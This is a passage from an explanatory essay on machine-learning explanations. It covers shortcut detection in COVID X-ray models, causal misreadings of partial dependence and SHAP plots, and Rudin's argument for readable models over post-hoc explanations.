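If $r$ of $n$ random swaps have a larger effect than the real one, the p-value is $(r+1)/(n+1)$. For the positive X-ray, none of the 1,000 random swaps had a larger effect, so the p-value was 1/1,001, or about 0.001. For the negative X-ray, the p-value was 0.005, which means four had a larger effect. This is strong evidence that the letter affected the output. But a random patch of an X-ray is mostly soft grey tissue, so a sharp white letter might have a large effect whatever its style. Swapping letters between two negative X-rays would have been a useful further control.

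The positive X-ray still had a 98.8% probability of COVID-19, so the network was also using other evidence, including the patient's position. In positive X-rays, the shoulders tended to be at the top edge of the image. When the researchers moved the shoulders to the top corners of a negative X-ray, the probability of COVID-19 rose from about 1 in 76,000 to about 1 in 120. Again, only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect, but the network still classified the X-ray as negative with high confidence. A shortcut can have a statistically significant effect without changing the classification, so it helps to report the size of the effect along with the p-value.

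The test on outside data can miss shortcuts too, because some work in more than one place. DeGrave and colleagues give the example of sex, which networks can detect from chest X-rays at any hospital. If COVID-19 were more common among men in both data sets, a network could use sex to do well on both. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of the disease. That goes slightly beyond the evidence, since they showed that such shortcuts could carry over but did not measure how much of the remaining performance came from shortcuts.

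### Removing the signal

Once someone has confirmed a shortcut, the obvious remedy is to remove the signal and retrain the model. Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether lay people could do this. Ten online workers each looked at LIME explanations of ten posts and marked words that the atheism classifier shouldn't use. The researchers retrained the classifier without each worker's words, which produced ten new classifiers. Five more workers then repeated the task for each of these, which produced 50, and a third round produced 250. Accuracy on the outside web pages rose as the rounds went on, although the workers didn't know about those pages.

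This took each line of three workers about 11 minutes in total. Each line removed about 200 words when the researchers chose the posts by the coverage rule and 157 when they chose them at random, and the coverage rule led to better classifiers. This result is some of the best evidence that explanations can help people without technical training improve a model. It may not carry over to images, where a worker can't remove a feature such as snow from the model the way they can delete a word.

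Removing a shortcut often makes a model look worse at first. The researchers' own cleaned version of the classifier lost 5.4 points on the original test set and gained 11.7 on the web pages. A developer who judged the repair by the original test set would therefore undo it. The cleaned version was still almost 20 points less accurate on the web pages than on the test set, perhaps because it relied on other shortcuts or because web pages differ from posts in other ways.

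With X-rays, it is usually easier to change the data collection. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek audited hundreds of models and found that network design made little difference, while better data made a large one. They recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases. If the share of positive cases is the same at each hospital, knowing which hospital took an X-ray doesn't help predict the diagnosis. Balancing the data this way removes shortcuts that identify the hospital, including ones nobody has noticed, but not those that arise within a hospital, for example if staff X-ray the sickest patients with a different machine.

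Users of a large language model can rarely retrain it or choose its training data, but they can still carry out the middle steps of the procedure. Karvonen and colleagues did so with a model that chose a television show mostly because it came first in a list. A user who learns this can ask several times, shuffling the list each time, so that position no longer consistently favors any one show, even though the model still responds to it.

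## Can explanations of a model show what causes the outcome in the world?

Even a model with no shortcuts is not a guide to causes. If a model predicts well at every hospital, and an explanation describes perfectly how it does so, the model may still rely on features that have no effect on the outcome. This is appropriate for a model built only to predict. Some of these features are effects of the outcome, as when a model predicts rain from open umbrellas. Others share a cause with the outcome, which statisticians call confounding. Yellow fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both, and they are a useful proxy for smoking if the records don't mention it.

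People often overlook the difference between what drives a model's output and what causes the outcome in the world. Sarpong and Commey list claims from published papers, such as that one feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon". No standard attribution method supports such a claim without strong assumptions about how the data arose.

### The patients with asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. One system learned readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. This pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which reduced their risk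 to below that of other patients.

Suppose that with ordinary care 20% of asthmatic patients and 10% of other patients would die, and that intensive care cuts the asthmatic patients' risk to 5%. If all the asthmatic patients and no others get intensive care, the recorded death rates will be 5% for asthmatic patients and 10% for the rest. A model that reproduces these rates predicts well as long as hospitals keep treating patients the same way. But if a hospital used the model to decide who could go home, asthmatic patients would be among the first to leave, and without intensive care 20% of them would die.

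In a sense, the model is even right about causes. If asthma gets a patient into intensive care, then asthma did lower the risk of death under the hospitals' existing practice. But the hospital needs to know how asthma affects a patient who stays at home, and the records contained few such patients.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers decided against using them on patients because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. A logistic regression also learned the asthma pattern, and so did a model that Caruana and colleagues later trained on the project's data, which has a separate graph for each feature's contribution to the risk. Anyone could see exactly what these two models computed, so the problem is not limited to post-hoc explanations. People recognised the asthma rule as dangerous because they already knew something about asthma.

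### When a plot of the model shows a causal effect

A causal reading is sometimes sound. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, work out when this is so for the partial dependence plot, a popular global explanation. To draw one for a feature $X$, one sets $X$ to some value $x$ in every record, runs the model $f$ on all of them, averages the outputs, and repeats this for other values:

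$$\mathrm{PD}(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}f(x,c_i),$$

where $c_i$ stands for the other features in record $i$. Pearl's back-door adjustment, a formula for estimating the effect of an intervention from observed data, is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X=x)]=\sum_{c}\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x,\,C=c]\;P(C=c).$$

A good predictive model's output is close to $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x, C=c]$, so both formulas compute the same average. The second one gives the true effect of $X$ on $Y$ if the other features $C$ meet two conditions, which together make up the back-door criterion:

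1. $X$ doesn't affect any of them, directly or indirectly.
2. They block every back-door path from $X$ to $Y$. A path is a series of cause-and-effect arrows that connects the two, whichever way the arrows point, and a back-door path begins with an arrow into $X$.

The simplest back-door path is $X\leftarrow Z\rightarrow Y$, where $Z$ is a confounder. Including $Z$ among the features blocks this path. Some paths contain a collider, which is a variable that two arrows on the path point into. These paths are already blocked, but including the collider, or anything it affects, can unblock them.

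Here is an example in which the second condition fails. Half of a company's customers have a high need for its product and half have a low need. Its sales staff give discounts mostly to customers who seem uninterested, so 80% of the low-need customers get one and only 20% of the high-need customers do. The table shows how many renew their subscriptions.

| | Without discount | With discount |
|---|---|---|
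| High need | 80% | 90% |
| Low need | 30% | 40% |

A discount raises everyone's chance of renewing by 10 points. If the company records need, the partial dependence is 65% with a discount (the average of 90 and 40) and 55% without, so the plot shows the true effect. If the company doesn't record need, even the best possible model can only learn the average renewal rate with and without a discount. Of the customers with a discount, 50% renew ($0.8\times40+0.2\times90$), because four-fifths of them have a low need, compared with 70% of those without one ($0.2\times30+0.8\times80$). The plot now shows renewals 20 points lower with a discount. It describes the model exactly, and no model could predict better from these records, but a company that trusted the plot would stop giving discounts and lose customers.

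*Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2023) gives an example where the first condition fails. It simulates parents' income $P$, school funding $F=2P^3$ and graduates' salaries $S=F-P^2$, with some noise. When $P$ rises from 1 to 1.5, funding rises from 2 to 6.75 and salaries from 1 to 4.5. But a partial dependence plot holds funding fixed, so even for a perfect model it shows salaries falling by 1.25. That is the correct direct effect of income, but someone asking how richer parents affect salaries wants the total effect, which includes the effect through funding. For a random forest, the plot showed salaries rising with income even with funding held fixed, when they should fall. This is probably because income and funding rise together so closely that it is hard to estimate their separate effects from the data.

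Zhao and Hastie therefore require a good predictive model and knowledge of the causal structure as well as a plot. They tried this on 39,797 news articles, treating the other features as possible confounders because editors usually choose the title last. Articles with extreme titles got up to 30% more shares, but the partial dependence plot showed an effect of no more than 10%. The smaller figure is more believable, although it still depends on the data including every important confounder. In another example, on cars' acceleration and fuel economy, three kinds of model gave conflicting directions for the effect.

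### Why customers renew

In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues built a larger version of the discount problem. They simulated 10,000 customers, so they knew every true effect, and trained a model to predict renewal from eight features. They hid from the model how much each customer needed the product and how many bugs the customer had run into. The table compares the SHAP plots with the true effects.

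| Feature | SHAP plot suggests | True effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | Negative | Slightly positive | Customers with little need get bigger discounts |
| Bugs reported | Positive | None | Customers who need the product report more bugs |
| Advertising spending | Positive | None | It follows usage and recent upgrades, which do affect renewal |
| Sales calls | Positive but too small | Positive | Part of the credit goes to later interactions with the customer |
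| Regional economy | Positive | Positive | It is independent of the other variables |

Discounts, advertising and bug reports were the three most important features by SHAP score, and all three were misleading. Nobody would conclude that bugs keep customers, just as doctors didn't believe that asthma protects people from pneumonia. The advertising result is more dangerous because the wrong conclusion sounds sensible. Dillon and colleagues point out that a company might discover the mistake only after it had spent the money.

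They corrected the estimate for advertising with double machine learning, which uses predictive models to remove the influence of measured confounders $W$:

1. Train a model to predict advertising spending $T$ from $W$, and keep the part it fails to predict, $\tilde T=T-\hat T(W)$.
2. Train another to predict renewal $Y$ from $W$, and keep $\tilde Y=Y-\hat Y(W)$.
3. Estimate the effect as the slope of $\tilde Y$ on $\tilde T$, which is $\sum_i\tilde T_i\tilde Y_i\big/\sum_i\tilde T_i^2$.

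If advertising causes renewals, customers who saw more of it than their usage and upgrades would predict should also renew more often than predicted. In the simulation they didn't (p = 0.85). SHAP helped somewhat, because a chart of which features carried the same information showed usage and upgrades as likely confounders.

The same method still estimated that discounts had a large negative effect, because the data didn't include customers' need for the product. In my smaller example, double machine learning likewise gives the correct +10 points if the company records need, but −20 if it doesn't. Dillon and colleagues conclude that when an important confounder is missing, a company needs some source of randomness, ideally an experiment with randomly assigned discounts.

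*Causal inference and model explainability tools for retail* (2025) reports getting the correct sign for an effect in real data by including several confounders in double machine learning. Getting the sign right is a weak test, but the SHAP plots for discounts and advertising would have shown the wrong sign.

Dillon and colleagues also advise that controlling for a feature is generally the safer choice when one is unsure about it. This is risky advice if the feature could be an effect of the outcome. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Blood glucose $G$ depends on the carbohydrates eaten, $C$, and on whether the patient has diabetes ($Y=1$) or not ($Y=0$):

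$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+\text{noise}.$$

In this example, breakfast is unrelated to diabetes, but glucose is a collider, so controlling for it creates a strong link between them. With their figures for the noise and how common diabetes is, a patient with a glucose reading of 130 has a 99% chance of diabetes if $C$ was 20, about 21% if it was 60, and almost none if it was 100. A large breakfast explains the high reading, so the doctor has less reason to suspect diabetes. The model correctly uses breakfast this way, and Shapley values correctly give a large breakfast a negative score. Someone who read that score causally would wrongly conclude that eating more carbohydrates prevents diabetes.

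### Shapley values with causal knowledge

Several researchers have tried to build causal knowledge into the scores themselves. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes and colleagues define the expected output with known features $S$ as

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr],$$

where the intervention takes place in the world and not just on the model's inputs. Setting one feature can therefore change others that it affects. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep the conditional version of $v$ but average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. This gives up Shapley's condition that interchangeable players get equal shares.

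Suppose a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone, adding 100 rentals for each extra degree, and that the season affects the temperature. If a day in October and a day in December are both 2 degrees colder than the yearly average, the model predicts 200 fewer rentals than average for each. But a typical October day is 3 degrees warmer than the yearly average, and a typical December day is 10 degrees colder.

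| Scores | October: season | October: temperature | December: season | December: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | −200 | 0 | −200 |
| Causal | +150 | −350 | −500 | +300 |
| Asymmetric | +300 | −500 | −1,000 | +800 |

Heskes and colleagues compared interventional, asymmetric and causal values for two real days in Washington, D.C., one in October and one in December, both with a temperature of about 13 °C. The interventional values are the same for both days. The asymmetric and causal values show that 13 °C was cold for October and mild for December. Asymmetric values give the season full credit for the temperature expected at that time of year, while causal values split that credit between season and temperature.

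Frye and colleagues applied their method to a neural network that predicts from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Ordinary Shapley values gave sex a small score. When the researchers put age, sex, native country and race before features they might influence, such as occupation and marital status, sex got the largest score. This could be important in an investigation of discrimination, because it shows how much sex can influence the output through other features.

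These methods require causal knowledge that neither the model nor its explanation provides. Frye and colleagues' method needs at least a partial order of causes and effects, and Heskes and colleagues' method also needs to know which features share a hidden cause. *shapr* (2025) describes software for both methods that leaves these causal assumptions to the user. Data often can't show which assumptions are correct. For example, Heskes and colleagues construct four causal structures that produce exactly the same correlations between two features but require different explanations. *Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to learn the structure from data with statistical tests, but such tests could not distinguish between those four structures.

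A wrong assumption about causal order can change the scores a lot. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is present. Each feature gets a score of 1/4. If someone assumes that the first feature comes before the second, the asymmetric scores become 0 and 1/2, even if the first has no effect on the second.

Even with the right causal structure, causal Shapley values explain the model's output, not the outcome itself. Martin and Haufe found that, in an example about diabetes, these values still give a large breakfast a misleading negative score. Their own method, cc-Shapley, gives breakfast a score of zero by intervening on all the features except the one it is scoring. But it gives high glucose a positive score, although glucose is a sign of diabetes in this example, not a cause. cc-Shapley therefore removes one source of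 misleading scores but doesn't show how changing a feature would affect the outcome.

Another method, do-Shapley, does address that question by intervening on the scored feature as well, and it gives neither breakfast nor glucose any credit for diabetes. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) extends it to real-world processes that nobody can run like a model. But the answer then comes mostly from the causal structure. Anyone who knows that diabetes raises glucose, and not the other way round, can conclude without a score that lowering glucose won't cure diabetes.

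### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

More modestly, researchers can use explanations to decide what to test. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues hoped for only this when they discussed causality. Zhao and Hastie also say that partial dependence plots "can suggest causal hypotheses", which researchers should then check with a carefully designed study. Even if most of its suggestions are wrong, an explanation can help if it narrows thousands of possible causes to a few that are inexpensive to test.

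In the pneumonia data, the graphs by Caruana and colleagues showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care. The risk also jumped at about ages 67 and 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance, and the second might mean that doctors treat people over 85 differently, or might just be noise. The paper doesn't establish whether these explanations are right, which would be useful for a hospital to know. The graph for heart rate looked so odd that the researchers checked the records. They found no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because someone had entered every normal rate as zero.

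In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (2024), Felix Wong and colleagues used laboratory experiments to test hypotheses drawn from explanations of their models. They measured how about 39,000 compounds affected the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and human cells, then trained neural networks to predict these effects from a compound's structure. The networks scored about 12 million other compounds, and a search algorithm looked for the part of each promising molecule that accounted for its high score. The researchers tested 283 compounds and found that active ones were more common in the groups that shared such a part. One new group also reduced infections with drug-resistant *S. aureus* in mice.

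This is good evidence that explanations can lead to useful discoveries, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The training data came from experiments in which researchers applied each compound to the bacteria, so no hidden trait of the bacteria determined which compound they received, and killing bacteria can't change a compound's structure. It was still uncertain which part of the molecule mattered, because some parts tend to occur together. The tests are therefore better evidence that the compounds work than that the highlighted part is why they work.

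Hypotheses about patients are much harder to test. A hospital can't ethically send asthmatic patients home to see how many die. Researchers could compare hospitals with different admission policies, but those hospitals may also differ in how sick their patients are, so the comparison would also need to account for confounding.

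## Would a model simple enough to read serve better?

Caruana and colleagues chose a readable model for the pneumonia data instead of explaining a neural network. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends readable models for high-stakes decisions in general. Lipton defended post-hoc methods because they preserve a model's accuracy, but Rudin argues that the explanations can't be trusted and that readable models are usually just as accurate.

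### An explanation that always matched the model

Suppose a bank fits a readable surrogate to its network. If the surrogate matches the network on every input, the bank can use the surrogate instead and discard the network. Otherwise, the surrogate gets the network's decision wrong for some applicants, or one in ten if the two agree 90% of the time. Rudin concludes that people can then trust neither the explanation nor the network.

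The bank can reduce this problem by running both models on each applicant and withholding the explanation whenever they disagree. But that check won't show whether the surrogate reached the same output in a different way, which Rudin considers the more important problem. Her example is COMPAS, proprietary software that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that it used race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. COMPAS may well use only variables that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history. Rudin would call models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

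The dilemma is a strong argument against surrogates but a weaker one against other explanations. The statement that an applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 isn't meant to reproduce the model, so it can be exactly true and still leave out nearly everything the model does. Rudin objects to incomplete explanations too. In one of her examples, the heat map explaining why a photograph might show a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the one explaining why it might show a flute.

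### How much accuracy a readable model gives up

Rudin compares COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information, with a list of three rules. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. An algorithm called CORELS found it by minimising

$$\text{share of people misclassified}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules},$$

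so that with $\lambda=0.01$, for example, each extra rule must remove at least one percentage point of error. On records from Broward County, Florida, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of true and false positives. The list is also easier to fill in correctly. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake ($1-0.99^{130}$), compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

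This is a good argument against buying COMPAS, but it has little bearing on complex models, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin thinks that people could read it if its owner published it. A 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO is better evidence. The organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but Rudin and colleagues entered a readable model, which won a prize. Rudin reports that black boxes did no better on the contest's data.

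That model was additive, like the one Caruana and colleagues used. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes the general form, which is

$$g\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y]\bigr)=\beta_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i).$$

Each $f_i$ is a curve one can plot, and $g$ converts the average outcome to a suitable scale, such as log odds. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular data sets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

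Black boxes have improved since then. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the standings of 99 methods on TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 tabular data sets. The explainable boosting machine is an additive model that may also include graphs for pairs of features. XGBoost adds up many decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Kumo-Tabular is a foundation model, a large network already trained on many other tables that needs no retraining for a new one.

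| Method | Readable? | Elo rating | Error that the best method would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | No | 1,957 | 4% |
| XGBoost, tuned | No | 1,336 | 18% |
| Explainable boosting machine, tuned | Yes | 1,220 | 21% |
| Random forest, tuned | No | 1,138 | 23% |
| Linear model, tuned | Yes | 949 | 35% |

*Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) explains that the difference between two Elo ratings determines how often one method should beat the other. On the usual scale, a method that trails by $\Delta$ points wins with probability $1/(1+10^{\Delta/400})$. The explainable boosting machine should therefore beat XGBoost on about a third of data sets, but Kumo-Tabular on only about one in 70. The last column shows the size of the difference in error. For yes-or-no predictions, TabArena scores methods by AUC, and removing 21% of the error would raise an AUC of 0.90 to about 0.92.

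So Rudin's claim holds up fairly well against the black boxes of 2018 but less well against those of 2026. It also holds up better for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, than for predicting quantities. The explainable boosting machine trailed XGBoost by 72 points on classification and 317 on regression.

Rudin's theoretical argument has the same problem. When data is limited, many different models are usually almost equally accurate, and Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large, it probably contains a readable model. But the set includes only models whose accuracy is close to the best available, and Rudin suggests boosted decision trees as the benchmark for that. If foundation models raise the benchmark, some readable models will drop out of the set.

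A benchmark also keeps the data fixed, while real projects can improve it. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. The team gained more by reading its models to find and correct mistakes in the data. This is an advantage of readable models, though post-hoc explanations can also prompt such corrections, as when online workers removed irrelevant words from the atheism classifier.

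There is also no single readable model that a developer can switch to. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression scored 0.22 on one data set and XGBoost scored 0.64, where 1 is perfect. A neural network designed to be readable scored 0.63, but it is much harder to understand than three rules. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared readable methods on 216 data sets and found no consistent ranking for classification. A developer therefore has to try several, and the ones that search for very short models take much longer to train.

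For photographs, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of an image with stored examples, such as the head of a typical blue jay, and add up the similarities. These networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were adapted from, but deep layers still compute the similarity, so a user can see that the network matched two heads without knowing whether it matched their colour or their shape. For language, no readable model comes close to what today's large language models can do.

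### Useful simplifications

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, the philosopher Will Fleisher (2022) answers the charge that explanations must be wrong by noting that deliberately false models often help people understand things in science. The ideal gas law, for instance, treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. Real molecules take up space and do attract one another, but the law correctly shows why the pressure in a sealed container rises when it is heated. Fleisher argues that a surrogate can likewise help people understand a network without matching it perfectly or calculating in a similar way.

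This is a good answer to the claim that any inaccuracy makes an explanation worthless, but it is a weaker defence of particular explanations. Physicists know what the gas law leaves out and roughly when it will fail, such as when a gas is about to condense. The recipient of a LIME explanation usually knows neither. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, also defends idealisation but asks how to separate it from deception. One reasonable test is whether the simplification is still accurate about what the user wants to know. A surrogate that ignores minor features passes if the user wants to know the main one, but a surrogate that relies on postcode when the network uses income fails, however often their outputs agree.

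### An apartment with three bathrooms

Rudin's argument suggests that people should do better with a model they can read. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 online workers, who estimated apartment prices in New York with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its output. The two-feature formula was

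$$\text{price}=\$350{,}000\times\text{bathrooms}+\$1{,}000\times\text{square feet}-\$260{,}000.$$

Everyone saw the same apartments, with all eight features listed, and the two models gave the same rounded prices for ordinary apartments. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each of the four groups and in a fifth group without a model. For each new apartment, participants with a model guessed its output, then saw the output and estimated the price themselves. People who saw the two-feature formula were clearly the best at guessing the output (p < 0.001). But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model (p = 0.5), although following it would have made them more accurate.

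The researchers also invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the formula prices at about \$1.5 million. People who could see the formula strayed less from this inflated price than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices found the same effect. Results were less clear for a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, where seeing the formula made people's price estimates worse but didn't significantly change how far they strayed from the model's price.

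In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw a model, and seeing the formula made no difference to how well they corrected the model's mistakes. In the fourth, with 800 people, the formula again made corrections worse, but the difference was no longer significant when a message warned participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd apartment. The results fit this idea, although nobody measured attention directly.

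These results are a problem for Rudin's side, because the formula was the model and so was perfectly faithful to it. People's failure to catch errors in studies of post-hoc explanations can't be due only to unfaithful explanations. But the results don't help defenders of post-hoc methods much either, since a perfect LIME explanation of this model would consist of the same weights and would presumably distract people just as much. A model that is readable in principle can also be hard to read. In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-feature formula were worse at guessing the output and estimating prices than any other group with a model.

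Seeing the formula did help the researchers. It added \$350,000 for every bathroom, so they knew at once what sort of apartment it would misprice. But seeing the formula made lay people slightly worse at noticing the error when they used the model.

### The three benefits compared

For people without technical training, the main advantage of a readable model is that they can read the model itself instead of a separate explanation that could be wrong. They can also see what it leaves out. COMPAS scores don't depend on how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Anyone who read the three rules would see that they leave out the seriousness of the crime too.

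But many readable models also need explaining. Thirty graphs in log odds would mean little to most loan applicants, and many people in the wine and mushroom study struggled with even a small tree or a list of weights. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of policy decisions in which readable models were not inherently easier to explain than black boxes. Rudin suggests using rules joined by "or". A bank might have hundreds of these, refusing anyone with four bad debts, for example, or anyone with one bad debt and a short credit history. Each rule that an applicant met is by itself an exact reason for the refusal. The letter should list them all, because an applicant who met three could put one right and be refused again.

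Readable models also make it easier for developers to find weaknesses, though an attacker who sees the formula can find them too. Rudin answers that people can't game a well-designed score, because they can raise it only by becoming better borrowers. Applicants who pay off their debts do become better borrowers, but others could raise their scores by lying on the form. Most research on attacks has concentrated on altered photographs, where the three-rule list and the additive model don't help. Networks that compare images with stored examples might be as easy to fool as other networks, since faint patterns could change the similarity scores.

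Anyone can see which features affect a readable model's output, such as whether it uses postcode, without needing SHAP. But the model doesn't show what causes the outcome in the world, as the asthma rule demonstrated, and Rudin says the same about predicting arrests. The Rashomon set is another reason for caution, because if many models with different features are equally accurate, the features in any one of them depend partly on which model the developer happened to choose.

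### Which to choose

A readable model that is nearly as accurate as the best black box is the better choice for decisions about people, such as loan or bail decisions, that rest on a few dozen meaningful facts. The case is strongest when the organisation and the person affected have opposing interests, because Bordt and colleagues' objection is much weaker if the organisation has to publish the model. Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. Guillaud's *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (2026) relays a similar call from the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who thinks the obstacle is that nobody will pay for a few conditions that people can apply in their heads.

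A rule that applies only when a readable model is as accurate as the black box will apply less often as foundation models improve. Rudin's weaker proposal, that anyone introducing a black box must also report the accuracy of readable alternatives, looks more useful now. A hospital or court could then see how much accuracy it would lose by using a readable model and decide whether to accept that loss.

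Post-hoc explanation is the better choice for images and language, where *Transparent AI* (2025) also expects black boxes to have a larger advantage. It is also better for research in which experiments will test what the explanation suggests. Even Rudin accepts that it can help in such cases. When a network that read chest X-rays was found to rely on the word "portable" printed on them, she wrote that an explanation would have been enough to reveal the problem. Post-hoc explanation is also often the only choice for people who don't control the model. A journalist or regulator investigating a bank's network has to find out what that network does, and can't replace it with a simpler model.
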